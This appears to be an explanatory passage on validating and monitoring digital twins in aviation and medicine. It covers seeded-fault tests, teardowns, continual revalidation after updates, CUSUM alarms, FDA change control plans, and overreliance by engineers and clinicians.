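Accidents are too rare to be used to test a twin. Babish puts the Air Force's losses from structural causes at about three aircraft per ten million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would lose one about every 37 years on average. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a twin keeps the rate at or below that level would take about ten million flight hours without a loss, or 111 years for this fleet.

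Failures of individual parts are more common, but airlines replace many parts before they fail. Suppose an airline replaces 100 pumps at 10,000 hours, and eight fail earlier, after 7,000 hours on average. A model trained only on the failures would learn a typical life of 7,000 hours, although the other 92 pumps were still working at 10,000. If the developer treats every removal as a failure, the model mostly learns the airline's replacement schedule. The developer should instead record each healthy pump as having lasted at least 10,000 hours. Even then, the data contain no information about how pumps perform beyond 10,000 hours, which an airline needs in order to extend the replacement interval.

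Inspection results are also unreliable labels. If 50 of 1,000 places are cracked and inspectors find 35, the records list the other 15 as sound. A twin that flagged exactly those 50 would appear to raise 15 false alarms. A twin that learned to flag only the cracks inspectors usually find would get a perfect score but be useless for finding the ones they miss.

Meissner and colleagues add that developers cannot always wait out a proposed new interval, and cannot put real faults into a safety-critical system on a flying aircraft. They note that developers therefore typically assume a model that predicts some related cases will also be valid beyond the experimental data. An assessor should question this assumption most closely.

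### Seeded faults, teardowns and trial operation

In a seeded-fault test, engineers run a part with a known fault, or cause a fault to develop, and record whether the monitoring system detects it. *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests* (Dempsey and Brandon, 2013) describes how NASA and the US Army planned such tests for gears like those in the nose gearbox of the Apache helicopter. The fault was pitting, in which small pieces of metal break away from the gear teeth. The researchers wanted to know whether the indicator that the monitoring system calculates from vibration responds to pitting.

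They began with helicopters that had developed pitting naturally. Photographs and reports from teardowns, in which engineers dismantle a part to examine it, showed what the damage looked like, and flight records showed how the indicator had behaved. They then designed a laboratory test with similar gears, materials and contact loads, in which they planned to overload the gears until pitting developed rather than cut a fault into the teeth. They calculated that they needed at least nine tests, based on the difference between damaged and undamaged helicopters.

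Starting a laboratory test from service data makes it more realistic, but the results may still not hold on the aircraft. Dempsey and Brandon cite a study of oil-cooler bearings on Black Hawk helicopters in which the indicator responded differently to damaged bearings on the aircraft and on a test stand. A threshold set in the laboratory could therefore give false alarms or miss faults in flight. The developer has to show that the indicator also works on the aircraft, or state how uncertain its performance there is.

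Teardowns are the most direct check on a single prediction, and Rajamani points out that maintenance shops already have much of this evidence. But shops usually dismantle parts because somebody suspected a fault or the parts reached a limit. If they open only the gearboxes that the twin flagged, they can count its false alarms but not the faults it missed. The airline should also open some gearboxes that the twin rated healthy, chosen at random where possible. Each teardown also needs a record of the twin's prediction from before the part was opened, so that nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the findings.

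In trial operation, the airline runs the twin alongside its existing maintenance schedule but acts only on the schedule. This tests the whole process on real aircraft, including lost data and faulty sensors, without adding much risk. But the trial finds defects slowly. If one inspection in 200 finds a defect, 1,000 inspections yield about five. A twin that detected all five could still have a true detection rate as low as 55 per cent. The airline would need 29 detections without a miss, or about 5,800 inspections, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 90 per cent. Inspectors also have to work without seeing the forecast, because they may look harder where it predicts a crack.

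| Evidence | What it tests well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded-fault test | Response to a known fault, including severe damage | Faults nobody thought to seed; differences between the rig and the aircraft |
| Teardown | Whether a particular prediction matched the part | Faults in parts that nobody opened; damage beyond the point of removal |
| Trial operation | Sensors, data links and staff in normal service | Rare faults; what happens after the existing interval |

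A developer who wants to extend an inspection interval from 10,000 to 15,000 cycles will probably need tests with seeded cracks to show how the part behaves up to 15,000 cycles and beyond, strain gauges to relate the test loads to those in service, and trial operation to show how often data go missing. The airline can then extend the interval in steps, perhaps to 11,000 cycles first, while still inspecting the aircraft that have flown the hardest missions at the old interval. If the cracks in those aircraft are longer than forecast, the airline can return the whole fleet to 10,000 cycles before any aircraft has gone far beyond it.

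## Monitoring and updating a twin in use

An airline that extends an inspection interval on a twin's advice relies on tests that engineers ran before the extension. Such tests can go out of date when mechanics repair a fitting, a patient starts a new drug, sensors age or a hospital replaces a scanner. Updating the twin can also make them out of date, because each update may produce a model that nobody has tested.

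Developers therefore need continual validation, repeating the comparison with reality for as long as the twin is in use. Sel and colleagues ask how often a medical twin needs revalidating, and point out that developers have to verify even a hardware change made to save money. Revalidating after every known change and monitoring for unknown ones in between makes more sense than revalidating at fixed intervals, because an annual check could come eleven months after a scanner upgrade. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) cites a survey which found that the number of publications checking twins against their counterparts during operation was "vanishingly low".

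### What an update does to earlier evidence

The smallest update changes only the twin's state, its description of the object's current condition. For example, an engineer measures a crack and enters the new length. The equations and constants stay the same, so the earlier validation still applies if it included cracks of that length.

Re-estimating a parameter is a larger change. If the engineer raises C in the Paris law, the checks on the code still hold, but the developer measured the forecast's accuracy with the old value. The accuracy evidence applies better to the new value if the developer validated the procedure for estimating C on many parts, instead of validating one value. Chen and colleagues describe a common procedure, the Kalman filter, which repeats the precision weighting from the crack-inspection example each time data arrive. It is fast, but its estimates can settle on impossible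 values, such as a negative stiffness, when the data contain little information about a parameter.

Retraining a network can change its output for any input, including inputs unlike the new data. A network retrained on winter flights may get worse at summer ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by changing only the network's last layers, or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Chen and colleagues cite a manufacturing study in which LoRA gave more accurate predictions than changing the last layers, after both sudden and gradual shifts. But a small change in the weights can cause a large change in a prediction, so the retrained network needs testing with either method.

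| Update | Evidence that still applies | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| State, such as crack length | All of it, within the tested range | Whether the new state is in that range |
| Parameter, such as C | Code checks; tests of the estimating procedure | Whether the value is plausible; forecasts made with it |
| Network, such as a learned correction | Checks on the mechanistic part alone | Accuracy on old and new cases; uncertainty intervals; refusals |

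### Four things to monitor

1. **Prediction errors.** Store each prediction before the observation arrives, then compare the two. Errors may be larger in some conditions than in others, so divide each by its usual size in those conditions.
2. **Inputs.** Check them against the range covered by validation, including combinations. A heavy aircraft and a high speed may each be familiar, although no test flight had both.
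3. **Physical parameters.** Plot each estimate over time beside its plausible range. An alloy's C should not rise steadily from one inspection to the next.
4. **The learned correction.** Record its share of each prediction. If a discrepancy term supplied 5 per cent of the forecast crack growth at release and supplies 20 per cent a year later, the equations now explain less of what happens.

Input checks can give the earliest warning because they do not have to wait for an outcome. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, a change in the data does not by itself show that the model has become inadequate. An aircraft that moves to a gentler route, for example, may leave the validated range without the forecast getting worse. Low errors can also mislead, because they come only from conditions the aircraft has met. If those were all easy missions, even five years of accurate forecasts are little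 evidence that the twin will be accurate on hard ones.

| Signal | Fault it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shift in one direction | The patient or machine has changed | A drifting sensor; a biased follow-up measurement |
| Inputs leave the validated range | People are using the twin on new cases | A changed unit or scanner setting; a faulty sensor |
| A parameter drifts | The property it represents has changed | The parameter is absorbing a sensor error or missing physics |
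| The correction grows | Missing physics has become more important | A parameter has changed but the software holds it fixed |

Updating can also hide a fault. Suppose a strain gauge's reading drifts upward by 1 per cent between inspections while the real stress stays the same. With m = 3, the crack grows about 3 per cent more slowly than the twin predicts from the recorded stress, so the twin lowers C slightly at each inspection. Each change is too small to notice. After ten inspections, the gauge reads about 10 per cent too high and C is about a quarter too low, but the forecasts are still accurate because the two errors cancel. When mechanics replace the gauge, the recorded stress is correct again but C is still too low, so the twin forecasts a remaining life about a third too long.

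A frozen copy of the released model would have revealed this drift. The copy receives the same inputs and new crack lengths but keeps its original C, so its errors grow while the updated twin's errors stay small. This comparison isn't enough to identify the cause, because a tougher batch of metal would produce the same pattern. The engineer also has to compare the gauge with a second one or look at other parts of the aircraft. If every forecast that uses the gauge has shifted, the gauge is probably faulty.

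Chen and colleagues describe a method that tries to locate the fault within the model. For each new observation, it calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to fit better. These changes average out to zero while the model is right, so a persistent change in one direction for one parameter suggests that the fault is in that part of the model. But the method would fail for the gauge, because crack lengths alone are not enough to separate the effect of C from that of the stress.

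### A test on a model crane

Mertens and Denil tested error monitoring on a laboratory crane about 70 cm wide. They recorded ten normal runs and set the alarm threshold for each error measure at its highest value in those runs. Wearing out the crane's bearings was impractical, so they simulated bearing wear by setting the model's top speed 2 to 20 per cent higher than the crane could reach.

The results depended heavily on the error measure. The root-mean-square error in the cart's speed revealed faults of 5 per cent or more, while the same measure for the container's swing revealed only faults of 15 per cent or more. Another measure missed even large faults. All the measures had worked in an earlier simulation with a different fault, a wrong rope length, so a developer cannot rely on simulation alone to choose one.

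This threshold would also cause many false alarms. If normal runs are alike, an eleventh run is as likely as any of the first ten to have the highest error, so each measure has a 1 in 11 chance of raising an alarm on the next normal run.

Mertens and Denil then re-estimated the top speed from the faulty runs. The true value was 0.282 m/s. Starting the search at the model's wrong value gave an average of 0.294 m/s, and starting 10 per cent lower gave 0.279 m/s. A twin that re-estimates its parameters automatically can therefore get different values depending on where the search starts. In their procedure, if re-estimation does not bring the twin back into agreement with the system, they conclude that the system's structure has changed and the twin needs new equations. Restored agreement does not show that the structure is unchanged, because adjusting a parameter can also compensate for physics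 missing from the equations.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

A small, lasting error is hard to see in any one observation. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Suppose a twin predicts an engine's exhaust temperature on every flight, and during validation its errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 5 °C. After each flight the software calculates the standardised error z and updates two sums, which both start at zero:

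z = (observed − predicted) / 5

S⁺ = max(0, previous S⁺ + z − 0.5)

S⁻ = max(0, previous S⁻ − z − 0.5)

S⁺ detects an engine running hotter than predicted, and S⁻ detects one running cooler. The allowance, 0.5, pulls both sums back towards zero while the errors are random. The alarm sounds when either sum passes the threshold, here 5.

If a worn part makes the engine run 5 °C hotter than predicted, z averages 1 and S⁺ rises by 0.5 per flight on average, so it takes about ten flights to reach 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact average numbers of flights and compares them with those for an alarm that sounds only when a single error exceeds three standard deviations.

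| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Flights until CUSUM alarm | Flights until single-error alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The single-error alarm detects large shifts slightly faster, so engineers often run both. The next table applies a simulated example from the same text to the engine. The temperature rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth flight.

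| Flight | z | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds on flight 12, the fifth after the change, although no single error reached even two standard deviations after the rise began.

These figures assume independent errors, but an engine's errors on consecutive flights may be correlated because the route and weather are similar. In an example from Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations raised one every 38 when each error had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and apply the CUSUM to the residuals. This slows detection. At a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the errors becomes a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations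 in the residuals, and the engine alarm would take nearly 30 flights to detect it.

An alarm can also occur when the average error has not shifted. In Bourazas's example, doubling the spread of the errors without changing their average triggered the alarm after about 15 observations, so the cause might be a noisy sensor. Intervals that were too narrow from the start would have the same effect, because dividing by too small a standard deviation makes every z too large in magnitude.

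If each engine has a false alarm every 465 flights, a fleet of 100 engines flying four times a day, or 400 flights in total, would have nearly one a day. Engineers who investigate a false alarm every morning will soon stop taking alarms seriously. By an approximation that Bourazas gives, raising the threshold from 5 to 8 would reduce false alarms to about one every 9,600 flights for each engine, or one every 24 days for the whole fleet, but finding a shift of one standard deviation would take about 16 flights instead of ten.

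### An engine on every flight and an operation once

At four flights a day, the airline finds the worn part within three days. A surgeon who uses a twin to plan an operation gets only one observation, and it comes too late to change the decision or undo the operation. If the prediction is off by one standard deviation, a single-error alarm has only a 2.3 per cent chance of detecting it.

A hospital can run a CUSUM across patients, but this monitors the software, not any one patient's twin. Suppose cardiologists use predicted FFR to plan two stent procedures a week and measure the pressure after each one. They would detect a shift of one standard deviation after about ten patients, or five weeks. If they measured only one patient in five, detection would take about 50 patients, or 25 weeks.

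Pooling patients can also hide an error that affects only one group. Suppose a scanner upgrade shifts the estimates by one standard deviation in patients with heavily calcified arteries, who make up a tenth of the total. The overall average moves by only 0.1 standard deviations, which is well below the allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM hardly responds. A separate CUSUM for calcified patients would respond, but two procedures a week would include only about ten such patients a year.

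Some patients fall between these two cases. A tumour twin updated with a scan every three months takes two and a half years to collect ten observations, which is too slow for a growing cancer. For twins like this, and for surgery, most of the protection has to come before the decision, from checking the inputs and parameters and, where possible, taking another measurement during the procedure.

### After an alarm

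The operator should decide in advance what happens when an alarm sounds, because the pressure to keep flying or operating will be greatest then.

Users should withhold a doubtful twin's prediction from any decision that relies on it. An airline can still use the twin to add inspections, but should no longer use it to postpone them.

One response to an alarm is to return to a simpler model or the standard procedure. The fallback must not share the suspected fault. A plain Paris law doesn't protect against a bad strain gauge if it uses data from the same gauge. The fallback may also be overdue when the alarm sounds. If the twin extended an inspection interval from 10,000 to 15,000 cycles, an aircraft at 13,000 cycles is 3,000 past the old limit. The airline needs a rule for such aircraft, such as inspection before the next flight. For a coronary patient the fallback is measurement with a pressure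 wire, and for ventricular tachycardia it is conventional mapping, so the equipment has to be available before a twin-guided procedure begins.

When a monitoring alarm goes off, engineers should first check units, software versions, missing data and sensor calibration, because these checks take only a few hours. Next they should look for recent repairs, new drugs or changes in use, and only then re-estimate a parameter. They should change the equations or retrain the network last, because retraining would probably stop the alarm whatever had caused it.

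**Revalidation before return to use.** Chen and colleagues report that most existing systems either stop the machine to revalidate an updated model or put the model straight into service on the assumption that it is better. In the alternative they describe, a "live" model keeps working while software updates an "idle" copy, tests it on new data, and swaps the two only if the copy passes. After a safety alarm, the live model should run only in the background, because its predictions are in doubt. The test data must be newer than the data used for the update, and the copy should also repeat the original tests, to check that the update has not made it worse on older cases.

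A model that passes these tests may still become inaccurate later. After a restart, engineers can make the CUSUM more sensitive by starting both sums at 2.5 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this detects a remaining shift of one standard deviation in an average of 6.4 observations instead of 10.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430.

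### Agreeing changes with the regulator in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device may need a new FDA submission, which is slow for frequent updates. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes together with the original device, so the manufacturer can later make them without a new submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still need a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the plan describe the specific changes, assess their benefits and risks, and include a protocol for making them. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

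A recent example is Heartvue.Proton, software that measures the heart's chambers and blood flow on MRI scans. Hodson (2026) reports that its makers announced FDA clearance, including a change control plan, on 2 September 2026, about five and a half months after submission. Under the plan, the company can improve its machine-learning models within agreed limits. A physician reviews every result.

Such a plan suits a manufacturer that retrains a model, tests it on a few hundred patients and sends the same new version to every hospital. A twin that updates for each patient is different, because 1,000 patients soon have 1,000 different models and nobody can test each on a few hundred cases. Entering a new scan or blood pressure is arguably normal use of the device. Retraining a network on one patient's data is much harder to justify, because that patient may provide only three or four measurements,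 and those used for retraining can't also independently test the new model.

A manufacturer could instead ask the FDA to review the updating rule. The plan would specify which quantities may change, how far small-vessel resistance may move, how large the learned correction may become, and when the software must stop and call a person. The manufacturer could test the rule on past patients by giving the twin their measurements in order and comparing each prediction with the next measurement. This would show how well the rule works on average and how often it makes a good model worse, but not whether the update for the next patient is right, so the hospital would still need the input and parameter checks for each patient. The approach seems workable for a few named parameters with known ranges, but much less workable for a network whose weights are all free to change.

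### Overreliance and lost skills

Engineers can easily come to trust an accurate twin too much. If 99 of 100 crack forecasts are right, an engineer who checks each one carefully finds no error 99 times, and the checks will probably become quicker and less thorough, including the check of the one wrong forecast. If engineers agree with the twin more often over time, the twin may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped checking.

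Overreliance also weakens the monitoring. An inspector who sees a forecast of "no crack" may look less carefully, miss a small crack and record the forecast as correct. The CUSUM raises no alarm because the forecast has influenced the observations it is checked against. The airline should therefore keep hiding the forecast from inspectors in a sample of cases, as it did in trial operation. A hospital can ask surgeons to write down their own plan before they see the twin's. Both can also include forecasts known to be wrong in training sessions and count how many people accept them.

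Users also need to know when the twin has changed. Sel and colleagues ask how hospitals should train staff in a twin's limits and tell them about updates. A surgeon who has learned that one version predicts values that are too low in calcified arteries may correct for it, and will overcorrect if the next version has fixed the problem. The twin should therefore show its version with each prediction, and update notices should list which errors have changed.

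The fallback depends on skills that staff practise less when they use the twin. Suppose four cardiologists each perform 50 pressure-wire measurements a year, and the software reduces that to ten each. If an alarm leads the hospital to stop using the software, it will need 200 measurements a year again, but its doctors will be out of practice and it will have fewer appointments set aside for the procedure.

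An airline can keep a random tenth of inspections on the old schedule. This keeps inspectors in practice and provides independent observations for monitoring the twin, including observations of parts it rates healthy. A hospital cannot thread wires into patients' arteries just to keep its doctors in practice. It can have one or two cardiologists do all the remaining measurements so that they stay proficient, and train the others on simulators. But two people cannot cover a sudden return to 200 measurements for long, so before the hospital comes to depend on the software, it should work out how many patients it could treat without it.
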